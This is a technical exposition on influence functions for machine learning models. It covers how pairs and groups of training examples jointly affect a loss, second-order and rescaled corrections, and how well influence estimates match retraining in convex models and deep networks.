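*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) had already given a formula for how changing a training label affects the loss on a test example. Geertsema and Geertsema add the full table of responses, its exact relation to influence, and a way to compute any row or column without building the rest. On HIGGS, computing one prediction's sensitivities to all million training labels took less than 0.2 seconds, after less than five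 minutes of setup.

### Limits of the evidence

That speed is possible because the network has only 3,841 parameters, so its exact Hessian fits easily in memory. The largest network in the tests had about 41,000 parameters and one hidden layer. Larger networks would need the approximate matrices described earlier, and the drop on MNIST suggests that these can reduce accuracy considerably.

The refits also favoured a local method like J. Each started from the trained parameters and continued until the gradient was again almost zero, so it followed the same minimum at which J was calculated. Training from a new random start could end at a different minimum, which would add differences in the predictions unrelated to the altered target. The random tests also changed one target at a time, mostly by modest amounts. J is a first-order estimate, so its accuracy for larger changes depends on how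 nonlinear the response is. In the housing test, its R² fell from 1.000 for a 5% increase to 0.977 for a 50% increase.

The residual identity does not apply to some losses. With absolute error (the L1 loss), the slope of the loss depends only on whether the target is above or below the prediction. Moving a target without crossing the prediction leaves the fit unchanged, so the example's column of J is zero. The example's influence is generally not zero, so it cannot be a multiple of that column. For example, the median minimises the total absolute error. The median of 0, 1 and 5 stays at 1 if the 5 becomes a 6, but deleting the 5 leaves 0 and 1, whose median is 0.5 by the usual convention. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, has the same problem in its linear part.

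## How two examples jointly affect a third loss

Summing influences ignores overlap between examples, so the estimate for a group can be far off even when each separate influence is accurate. Heo and colleagues designed their interaction term to correct for this overlap in each pair. In linear and logistic regression, the term splits into two residuals and a similarity, as influence does, but the similarity now depends on the loss we measure.

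### Why separate effects do not add up

Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training targets, which are 0, 0, 6 and 6, so its prediction is 3. Deleting one of the 6s lowers the prediction to 2, and deleting both lowers it to 0. The joint drop of 3 is larger than the sum of the two separate drops, which is 2, because the remaining 6 still raises the mean when only one is deleted. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss on a test example with target 6 rises by 3.5 when we delete one of the 6s and by 13.5 when we delete both.

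Adding examples has the opposite result. If the training set contains only the two 0s, adding one 6 raises the prediction to 2, and adding both raises it to 3, not the 4 we get by summing their separate effects. Summing therefore understates the joint effect of removing near-duplicates and overstates the joint effect of adding them.

For least squares, *Most Influential Subset Selection* gives the size of the error. If the training set contains k identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, then removing all of them changes any prediction by

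$$\frac{k(1-h)}{1-kh}$$

times as much as removing one. In the toy case, k is 2 and h is ¼, so the ratio is 3. The ratio is always greater than k and has no upper limit. It grows without bound as kh approaches 1, where the copies are the only examples that determine some combination of the parameters.

Two examples that are not copies can also reinforce each other, or cancel out. When we delete a and b from a least-squares fit, the prediction for a third example c changes by

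$$-\frac{(1-h_{bb})\,h_{ca}r_a+(1-h_{aa})\,h_{cb}r_b+h_{ab}\,(h_{ca}r_b+h_{cb}r_a)}{(1-h_{aa})(1-h_{bb})-h_{ab}^2}.$$

If $h_{ab}$ is zero, this is the sum of the exact effects of the two single deletions. Otherwise $h_{ab}^2$ makes the denominator smaller, which amplifies the joint effect. The last part of the numerator can have either sign, and it can cancel so much of the rest that deleting both examples has less effect than deleting one of them.

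These effects matter to researchers checking whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of observations. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of small loans with more than 16,500 households, in which dropping 15 households changed the result to a statistically significant one of the opposite sign. Nobody can try every set of 15, so analysts rank observations by their individual effects and drop the top ones. This can fail because of masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another.

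A simple remedy is to drop the most influential example, refit the model, recompute all the effects and repeat. In Huang and colleagues' tests on linear regression, this was the only method that never failed. *Most Influential Subset Selection* also compared this procedure with one-pass ranking on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the procedure found groups with larger effects in all three. It can still miss the most influential group. If the most influential single example is not in the most influential pair, the procedure drops that example first and so cannot find the pair.

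### Group effects on real data

Summed influence can still rank groups well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose examples would act together, such as those that shared a feature value, belonged to the same cluster or had a large influence on the same test point. When they retrained without each group, the rank correlation between summed influence and the actual effect was 0.89 to 0.99.

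The sums were much less accurate as estimates of the effect's size. They usually understated it, as the toy case suggests, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

Correlations were also high for groups that arise naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on genre. The number of examples a worker contributed did not predict the worker's influence on test performance.

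Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlations were so high. They proved that influence understates the effect of removing copies of one example, up to higher-order terms. But they constructed other groups for which summed influence had the opposite sign to a more accurate approximation, so summed influence is not guaranteed to rank groups well.

They trace most of the error to the formula's two linear approximations, one for the parameter shift and one for the measured loss. Heo and colleagues correct only the loss approximation.

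### Deriving the interaction term

Write f for the loss that we measure after removing a and b. It can be the loss on one example c or the average loss over a test set. Let $H_f$ be its Hessian at $\hat\theta$, and δ the shift in the parameters when a and b go. Expanding f to second order gives

$$f(\hat\theta+\delta)-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla f^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_f\,\delta.$$

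Influence keeps only the first term. Heo and colleagues keep both, but they still use the first-order estimate of the shift, which is the sum of the separate shifts:

$$\delta\approx\frac1N(u_a+u_b),\qquad u_i=H^{-1}g_i.$$

Substituting this and multiplying out the quadratic form gives

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\nabla f^\top u_a+\frac1N\nabla f^\top u_b}_{\text{summed influence}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{2N^2}(\kappa_{aa}+\kappa_{bb})}_{\text{each example alone}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\kappa_{ab}}_{\text{interaction term}},\qquad \kappa_{ab}=u_a^\top H_f\,u_b.$$

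The two middle terms would appear even if we removed each example separately. Only the last term involves both a and b. (Heo and colleagues use "interaction term" for the whole quadratic part.) A larger group has one interaction term for every pair of its members.

If we add a and b to the training data instead of removing them, both shifts change sign, so the linear terms change sign while the quadratic terms stay the same. A positive interaction term therefore raises the estimated loss in both cases. Compared with the sum of the separate estimates, removing two helpful examples raises the loss more, and adding them lowers it less.

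### Residuals and a new similarity

In linear and logistic regression, $g_i=-r_ix_i$, so the parameter shift is $u_i=-r_iH^{-1}x_i$. Substituting this for both examples, the minus signs cancel:

$$\kappa_{ab}=r_a\,r_b\;x_a^\top M\,x_b,\qquad M=H^{-1}H_fH^{-1}.$$

The residuals come from the two removed examples. The target loss f enters only through $H_f$, which compares the two parameter shifts by their effect on f. A direction in which f is flat adds nothing to the similarity, however far removing each example moves the parameters along it.

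The formula becomes simpler when f is the loss on a single example c. The Hessian of that loss is $w_cx_cx_c^\top$, where $w_c$ is 1 in linear regression and $p_c(1-p_c)$ in logistic regression. The interaction term is then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\kappa_{ab}=w_c\,r_ar_b\,h_{ac}h_{bc}=\frac{w_c}{r_c^2}\,(r_ar_ch_{ac})(r_br_ch_{bc}).$$

The two brackets are the influences of a and b on c. When c is a single example and the model has one output, the interaction term is a multiple of the product of these influences, so it adds no information about how a and b are related. Two near-duplicates and two very different examples have the same interaction term if their influences on c are the same. The interaction term can depend on how a and b are related, beyond their separate influences, only when f averages over several examples or the model has several outputs.

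For a deep network with several classes, the chain rule replaces each feature vector with the matrix of output gradients, and each residual becomes a vector:

$$\kappa_{ab}=r_a^\top\left(J_a\,M\,J_b^\top\right)r_b.$$

The matrix in brackets has the same form as the kernel matrix for influence, with M in place of $H^{-1}/N$. The estimate again requires the parameters to stay close to $\hat\theta$.

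### Redundant and complementary pairs

In logistic regression, if $x_a^\top Mx_b$ is positive, the interaction term is positive when the labels of a and b agree and negative when they differ. Heo and colleagues conclude that similar examples are redundant when they share a label and complementary when they don't.

For example, suppose a classifier distinguishes cats (label 1) from dogs (label 0), and the test set contains one cat and one dog. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding a new photograph of a cat to the training data raises the logit by 0.4 for the test cat and by 0.2 for the test dog, which resembles it. Adding a new photograph of a dog lowers the logit by 0.2 for the test cat and by 0.4 for the test dog. Assume also that the shifts add up when we add two photographs.

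| Photographs added | Logit shift, test cat | Logit shift, test dog | Change in average loss | Sum of separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one cat | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.038 | – |
| one dog | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.038 | – |
| the cat twice | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.051 | −0.075 |
| the cat and the dog | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.095 | −0.075 |

Each photograph lowers the loss on its own class and raises it somewhat on the other. A second copy of the cat lowers the loss on the test cat by less than the first did, because that loss is levelling off, and raises the loss on the test dog by more. If the second photograph is the dog instead, each photograph undoes most of the harm the other does. The interaction term is 0.025 for the two cats and −0.020 for the mixed pair, and these terms account for nearly all of the difference between the last two columns.

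"Complementary" means much less with only one test example, c, because the interaction term is then negative only if one training example helps c and the other harms it. Their shifts partly cancel, so the model stays closer to where it was.

The rule weakens with more than two classes, for the same reasons that apply to influence. In the earlier ten-class example, redundancy is nine times as strong as complementarity. A cat and a dog that the network mistakes for foxes are redundant despite their different labels.

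The rule also requires a positive similarity. When $H_f$ has no negative eigenvalues, as in linear and logistic regression, $x_a^\top Mx_a$ cannot be negative, so exact duplicates with the same label are never complementary. Two different examples can have a negative similarity under $M$ even if they share features, as the two spam emails did under $H^{-1}$.

In a deep network, $H_f$ can have negative eigenvalues because it includes the curvature of the network itself. Splitting the interaction along the eigenvectors $v_k$ of $H_f$, with eigenvalues $\mu_k$, gives

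$$\kappa_{ab}=\sum_k\mu_k\,(v_k^\top u_a)(v_k^\top u_b).$$

Where $\mu_k$ is negative, f curves downwards, and two shifts in the same direction lower the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. If such directions dominate, even two identical examples count as complementary.

### The change in the parameters that the expansion omits

Heo and colleagues expand the target loss to second order but the parameter shift only to first order. A consistent expansion needs both. Differentiating the path of the minimiser a second time, and leaving out third derivatives of the loss, gives

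$$\delta\approx\frac1Nu_S+\frac1{N^2}H^{-1}H_S\,u_S,\qquad u_S=u_a+u_b,\qquad H_S=\nabla^2\ell_a+\nabla^2\ell_b.$$

As with a single deletion, the second term accounts for the change in curvature from removing the examples. Its effect on the target loss is $\frac1{N^2}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}H_Su_S$, which is of the same order in N as the interaction term.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019) had already modelled this change in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. They shift the removed weight onto the remaining examples so that the total stays constant, which multiplies the terms by factors close to 1 for small groups. They also drop the third derivatives, which is exact for squared error and an approximation for cross-entropy.

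Heo and colleagues argue that this correction has no pairwise structure comparable to their own. But Basu and colleagues split their estimate into an additive part and a sum over pairs. For linear and logistic regression, with the loss on c as the target, the part that links a and b is

$$r_c\,h_{ab}\,(w_a\,h_{ac}\,r_b+w_b\,h_{bc}\,r_a),$$

up to the factors just mentioned. Unlike the interaction term for a single example, it contains $h_{ab}$, the similarity of the two removed examples to each other. It therefore captures something about near-duplicates that the interaction term leaves out.

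The five-point regression from earlier shows how much this can matter. Suppose we delete points 3 and 4 and measure the loss on point 1, whose target is 1. Refitting to the other three points gives the parameters (1.5, 1), so the prediction for point 1 falls from 2.29 to 1.5 and its loss from 0.827 to 0.125.

| Estimate | Change in the loss on point 1 |
|---|---|
| Summed influence | −0.42 |
| With the quadratic terms of Heo and colleagues | −0.37 |
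| With the second-order change in the parameters as well | −0.60 |
| Sum of the two exact single deletions | −0.65 |
| Exact joint deletion | −0.70 |

The correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The quadratic terms add 0.05 because the loss on point 1 levels off as the prediction approaches its target, but the second-order change in the parameters contributes −0.23. The interaction term for the two points also has the wrong sign. It is +0.025, whereas deleting both points lowers the loss by 0.048 more than the two single deletions combined. The term omits a contribution of −0.064, which would bring the total to −0.039.

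Leverage is unusually high in such a small set, and we have deleted two fifths of the data. With many more examples, both second-order terms would be small compared with the summed influence, but neither would become small compared with the other, since both shrink as 1/N².

Their relative size depends more on the target loss, because the gradient ∇f multiplies the omitted term but not the interaction term. Point 1 has the largest residual in the dataset, so its gradient is large and the omitted term dominates. The total training loss has zero gradient at the minimum, so the omitted term vanishes and, as *Most Influential Subset Selection* points out, every influence score is zero. When we delete points 3 and 4, the quadratic terms give an increase of 0.37 in the total loss over all five points, while the actual increase is 2.64. The correction has the right sign and is complete to second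 order, but higher-order terms account for most of the change.

An average test loss probably lies between these extremes. If the test data resemble the training data and the model has not overfitted much, the gradient of the average test loss is small at $\hat\theta$, which makes the interaction term relatively more important.

### Comparison with retraining

Basu and colleagues tested their correction by removing between 1.6% and 60% of the training examples and retraining. For logistic regression, the corrected estimates correlated better with the results of retraining than summed influence did. When they removed more than 36% of the handwritten digits in MNIST at random, the correlation almost always improved by more than 40%. When each group came from a single class, it improved by at least 15%, even for fairly small groups. For a network with two hidden layers, both methods underestimated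 the effects of removal, and neither correlated significantly with them.

Heo and colleagues used six combinations of dataset and model. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST, small fully connected networks on MNIST, images of clothing and two regression datasets (Concrete and Parkinsons), and a nine-layer convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each combination they built 50 groups of 400 training examples each (100 each for the smaller Concrete dataset). Each group consisted of a random example and its nearest neighbours by predicted probabilities, or by the prediction itself in regression. For each group, they retrained the model from scratch without it and recorded the change in average test loss.

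Adding the quadratic terms gave the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases. It raised the correlation by as much as 0.67 over summed influence, and made it clearly positive even where summed influence had a correlation close to zero. TRAK and TracIn, which also add up individual scores, did about as well as summed influence.

Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to summed influence gave unstable results. Adding it on top of the quadratic terms either changed the correlation little or made it much worse. Heo and colleagues attribute this to non-convex training, where the minimiser may not move smoothly as the example weights change. The small gradient of the average test loss may also explain why including the omitted term helped so little, but neither explanation fully accounts for the large drops in correlation.

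The groups were a favourable test for the interaction term. Heo and colleagues chose groups of similar examples because additive estimates are known to fail on them. Such groups have many positive interactions, which additive estimates leave out. In a random group, positive and negative interactions would partly cancel, so the improvement might be much smaller.

Heo and colleagues also averaged the interaction term over all pairs of examples from each pair of classes, for three of the models, and looked at images from the extreme cases. Pairs within one class had the highest averages, and pairs of different classes that look alike had the lowest. They take this as support for the sign rule.

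Much of the pattern follows from algebra, however. Let $\bar u_i$ be the average parameter shift of the examples in class i. The average interaction between classes i and j is $\bar u_i^\top H_f\,\bar u_j$. If $H_f$ has no negative eigenvalues, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this average cannot exceed the larger of the two within-class averages, so the highest average is always within a single class. The gradients sum to zero at the minimum of an unpenalised training loss, so the parameter shifts do too, and some pairs of different classes must therefore have negative averages. The informative finding is that the most negative pairs look alike, but this is only a qualitative check, because the images cannot show whether removing such pairs changes the test loss by the estimated amount.

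### Choosing training data

The interaction term also provides a way to choose new training examples one at a time. If S is the set already chosen, the estimated change in the target loss from adding a candidate i is

$$-\frac1N\nabla f^\top u_i+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j\in S}\kappa_{ij}+\frac1{2N^2}\kappa_{ii}.$$

The procedure adds the candidate with the lowest value and updates the sum. The first term favours examples that help on their own, and the second penalises those similar to the examples already chosen.

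Heo and colleagues first tried this with small networks, choosing subsets from pools of 5,000 images. Picking the images with the highest individual influence gave a worse model than picking at random, because small subsets came from only a few classes. When the interaction term was included, the chosen images covered the classes about as evenly as a random sample and gave a lower test loss.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to follow instructions. For each of seven tests of reasoning and reading, they separately chose 13,534 examples, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000. The table shows the average score over the seven tests and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

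| Selection method | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 |
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| NV-Embed (similarity of text embeddings) | 61.82 | 57.97 |
| LESS (cosine similarity of gradients) | 61.17 | 41.83 |
| RDS+ (similarity of the model's internal representations) | 61.09 | 58.44 |
| Summed influence | 57.31 | 19.35 |

Selection with the interaction term beat random choice on all seven tests and had the best score on five. The greedy step added only about 50 seconds per test to the roughly 31 GPU-hours of preparation that summed influence also requires.

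GSM8K accounts for half of the difference in average score between the two influence methods. Without it, the gap would still be sizeable, at 69.2 versus 63.6. Random choice also had a higher average than all four other methods, so avoiding redundancy seems to matter a lot in this pool.

These scores do not show how accurate the interaction terms are. Any penalty for similarity might have prevented the redundant choices, and Heo and colleagues did not compare their method with summed influence plus a simpler diversity penalty.

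## How well the predicted effects match retraining

Whether influence is accurate depends on what we compare it with, and researchers make three different comparisons.

The first check tests the algebra. We compute $\frac1N g_b^\top H^{-1}g_a$ from the loss gradients and $r_ar_bh_{ab}$ from the residuals and output gradients, then compare the two. The chain rule guarantees that they are equal, in a deep network as much as in a linear model, so a mismatch means a mistake in the code. Agreement doesn't show that they correctly predict the effect of deleting an example. In the spam filter, both expressions give −0.059, while retraining without the example changes the loss by −0.071.

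A local refit removes training example a and continues training from the trained parameters until they settle nearby. Retraining from scratch also removes a, but starts again from initial parameters, often with a new random seed. The two reach the same minimum in a strictly convex model but usually not in a deep network, where an estimate can closely match the local refit and still fail to predict the result of retraining from scratch.

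### Convex models

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a ten-class logistic regression on MNIST, with 55,000 training images, 7,840 parameters and an L2 penalty. They picked a misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, positive or negative. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on the test image matched closely. Because they chose the training images by estimated influence, they could not have found any whose effect the formula wrongly estimated as near zero.

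The predicted effects still matched retraining when the inverse Hessian was only approximated. The iterative approximation samples one training image per step, and ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates without using every image. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

They also tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss has a kink and so violates the formula's assumptions. Setting the derivatives at the kink to zero made the formula overestimate the effects considerably, because the second derivative then contains no information about how close an example is to the kink. Koh and Liang kept the trained model but calculated influence with a smooth curve in place of the hinge:

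$$t\log\left(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\right).$$

Here s is the score multiplied by the label (plus or minus one), and the curve approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1.

### When there are almost as many parameters as examples

The digit classifier had seven training images for every parameter. With fewer examples per parameter, leverages rise and the formula underestimates the effects of deletion, even in logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, studied this by training logistic regressions with a mild L2 penalty on six two-class problems, mostly using features from a pretrained network.

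| Task | Training examples | Features | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Trucks or cars | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, any value below 1 in the last column would be the average leverage. In linear regression, the exact effect on predictions of an example with a leverage of 0.8 is five times the first-order estimate. The penalty lowers the leverages, but a mild one may not lower them much.

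To correct this, Rubinstein and Hopkins divide each example's estimated parameter shift by $1-w_ah_{aa}$, where $w_ah_{aa}$ is the example's logistic leverage. For a single deletion, this gives the corrected Newton step from the section on logistic regression. For a group, they add its members' corrected shifts. A full Newton step for the group would account for all the removed curvature at once, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group. The corrected shifts need only one inverse for the whole dataset.

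They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, both at random and in clusters, and retrained. They then compared the actual and estimated changes in predictions, test loss and loss on the full training set, including the removed examples. In nearly every case on the first five tasks, the rescaled estimates closely matched the actual changes and were close to the full Newton step estimates. The ordinary estimates were typically too small.

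In a further test on random subsets of the film reviews, the two estimates agreed when there were far more examples than features. As the subsets shrank, only the ordinary estimate got worse. In another test, on the dog and fish data, ordinary influence became accurate only when the penalty was strong. The penalty adds curvature that remains after an example is deleted, so a strong penalty makes each example's own curvature matter less.

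The correction also helps detect poisoned data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabeled test image to the truck and car data, trained the model and estimated how removing the image would change its own logit. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the change, because a poisoned example with high leverage shrinks its own residual. The rescaled estimate came much closer.

Rescaling corrects for each example's own curvature but not for the overlap between examples. In the earlier toy case, the targets are 0, 0, 6 and 6, and deleting both 6s lowers the mean by 3. Ordinary influence predicts a fall of 1.5, the rescaled version predicts 2, and a full Newton step predicts exactly 3. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step for small groups if no example has a leverage too close to 1 and different examples have small Hessian-weighted similarities.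 Near-duplicates violate the second condition. The proven bound on the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step grows with the square of the group's size, and it does not cover the Newton step's own error.

### What a correlation can hide

Most studies report how well the estimates correlate with the results of retraining. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, whatever its slope, and the Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number changes neither correlation, just as it leaves the linear datamodeling score unchanged. If every example in a linear regression had a leverage of 0.8, the formula would estimate each change in a test prediction at a fifth of its true size, but both correlations would still be exactly 1.

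Plotting the estimates against the diagonal, as Rubinstein and Hopkins do, reveals errors in the size of the predicted effects. So does the R² that Geertsema and Geertsema used for changes of target. These errors don't matter to someone who only needs the order of the effects, to check the labels of the most influential examples first, but they do matter to someone who wants to know whether deleting one patient's record would reverse a prediction.

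### From one success to "fragile"

Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST images. After 500,000 steps it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes in loss. They measured those changes by deleting an image and training for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, rather than retraining from scratch.

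In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far this success extends. They began with a small network trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, so that they could compute the exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they took the most influential sixth of the training examples, removed each one in turn, and refitted the network each time, starting from the trained parameters.

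With weight decay, an L2 penalty on the parameters, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.508. The Hessian then had no inverse, so it required damping, and the estimated parameter shifts were much further from the actual ones. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also considerably less accurate in deeper networks, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was higher.

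These failures occurred in local refits with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, so random initialisation and random batches cannot explain them. Approximating the inverse Hessian also explains little, because replacing the exact inverse with the iterative estimate lowered the correlation only slightly, though the drop was larger in deeper networks.

Basu and colleagues then tested larger image networks and found that the accuracy of the predicted effects varied greatly between test images. On ImageNet, they judged that even the leave-one-out results were sometimes noisy and inaccurate, partly because of how the model had been trained and how far it had converged. A low correlation on ImageNet could therefore come from a bad estimate or from an unreliable measurement of the true effect.

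### Five sources of disagreement

Two years later, Bae, Ng and colleagues split the disagreement into parts in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression, but only 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary fully connected network. The perceptron's correlation was 0.974 when they compared the same kind of estimate with the result of optimizing a different objective, which keeps the network near its trained state.

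They get from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, each of which adds a difference.

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the initial parameters and continuing from the trained ones. Suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and two examples with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets of 1. Gradient descent takes the parameters to (1, 1). If we delete the second example and continue from there, nothing changes, because the model already fits the first. If we start again from (0, 0), the parameters end at (1, 0), and the prediction for the deleted example is 0 instead of 1. Influence predicts no change because both residuals are zero after the original training, which matches the result of continuing but not of retraining from scratch.

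The *proximity gap* comes from damping, because refitting without the penalty that it implies would move the parameters further.

The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stopped before reaching a minimum. Further training then changes the model even if we delete nothing. To isolate the effect of the deletion, Bae and colleagues remove this change by replacing the training loss with the Bregman term described earlier, which the current parameters already minimize. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means training on the network's own predictions instead of the original targets.

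The *linearisation error* comes from approximating a curved path with a straight line. The *solver error* comes from approximating the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang reported that their sampling method was more accurate than conjugate gradients, a standard way to solve such systems. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping strengths for the two methods.

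To measure each part, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and recorded how far the network's outputs on the training data moved at each step. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) and a small language model. The first three gaps dominated in every network, and the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most. In the language model, trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

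The table shows how well influence estimates correlate with three kinds of refit, for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST images. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

| Kind of refit | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from initial parameters | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
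| Continuing from trained parameters | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Proximal objective | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

Individual figures in the first two rows mean little, because with 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities have a correlation above 0.2 in absolute value about 40% of the time. Where the two correlations differ widely, as for the perceptron in the first row, a few extreme points probably account for the Pearson value. But the difference between these two rows and the last row is much too large and consistent to be chance.

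The high correlations in the last row are not very surprising, because linearising the proximal objective gives exactly the damped Gauss-Newton estimate. The comparison therefore tests only the linearisation and the solver, not whether the model would have behaved differently if it had never seen the example. The objective also contains the same damping as the estimate, so changing the damping changes both, and we cannot use their agreement to choose the best damping.

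In Bae and colleagues' experiments, more weight decay reduced all five parts of the disagreement between predicted effects and retraining, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more of the training set sharply increased the linearisation error. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, whereas Basu and colleagues had found lower correlations in wider networks. Both results can hold because linearisation is only one part of the total disagreement. The two studies conflict on depth, which had no strong effect in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

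Bae and colleagues conclude that influence accurately estimates something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, and that this estimate is often good enough. For instance, finding mislabelled examples does not require exact leave-one-out effects.

### How long the prediction lasts

A different test is to reweight an example, keep training, and measure for how many steps the prediction stays accurate. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) studies this.

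Give a's loss an extra weight ε throughout training, and let $s_t$ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to ε after t steps. Differentiating one step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, gives

$$s_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,s_t-\eta\,g_{a,t},$$

where $H_t$ and $g_{a,t}$ are the Hessian of the current training loss and a's gradient at that step. The last term is the direct push from a. The term with $H_t$ describes how the training loss responds to the displacement that earlier pushes caused. TracIn keeps only the direct pushes.

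Where the curvature is positive, $s_t$ converges to the influence formula's prediction, $-H^{-1}g_a$, but negative curvature keeps pushing the parameters further away. The earlier formula for resumed training multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by $(1-e^{-\mu t})/\mu$, where t is the sum of the learning rates. Schioppa and colleagues report a most negative eigenvalue of about −5 for one of their image networks. If that curvature stayed constant, the factor would be 29 at t = 1 and about 4,400 at t = 2, compared with 1 and 2 in a flat direction, so two runs that differ slightly in one example's weight would soon have very different parameters.

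They prove an upper bound on this distance that grows exponentially with the summed learning rate. To test whether the distance actually grows that fast, they took partly trained models and gave 16 training examples extra weight, keeping the order of the batches and all other random choices fixed. The distance between the reweighted and original runs grew exponentially, fast at first and then more slowly, for both a BERT language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

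They then measured how the accuracy of the predictions changes over further training steps. They reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in separate runs and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, influence scores correlated strongly with the actual changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. The random choices were again the same in every run, so training noise did not cause the decline.

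Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence can predict the effects of only a limited amount of further training, so it is a mistake to compare it with retraining from scratch. They suggest using it for short corrections. Given a misclassified test example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabelled them with the correct class and took up to 50 training steps with extra weight on those examples. This corrected BERT's errors much more often than relabelling random examples of the same class. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%, perhaps because the influence scores were less accurate for that model.

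Their result is consistent with the good match with the proximal objective, because that objective's penalties keep the parameters near their starting point, while ordinary training lets small differences grow.

### One example is hard to measure

When training is random, retraining on the same data gives a different model. Comparing one run with example a to one run without it therefore measures a's effect plus the random difference between the runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out results are noisy and that a low correlation with them need not mean that the influence estimates are wrong.

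A short calculation shows how large this problem can be. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true removal effects across training examples, and σ the standard deviation of the measured loss between random runs. If we average K runs for each deletion, even perfect estimates have a correlation with the results of only about

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}}.$$

If σ is 20 times τ, the expected correlation is 0.05 with one run per deletion, 0.45 with 100 runs and 0.89 with 1,600.

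Mlodozeniec and colleagues deleted single examples from the Concrete dataset and retrained a small network from scratch with independent seeds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero on individual runs, but it rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred. The method predicted the average effects even though they were tiny.

The predictions in that test came from unrolled differentiation, which applies the recursion for $s_t$ through every step of training and usually takes much more computation than the influence formula. In a separate test on the same dataset, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the influence formula late in training. Even if both figures came from the same examples, the correlation between the influence formula and retraining could be as low as 0.62.

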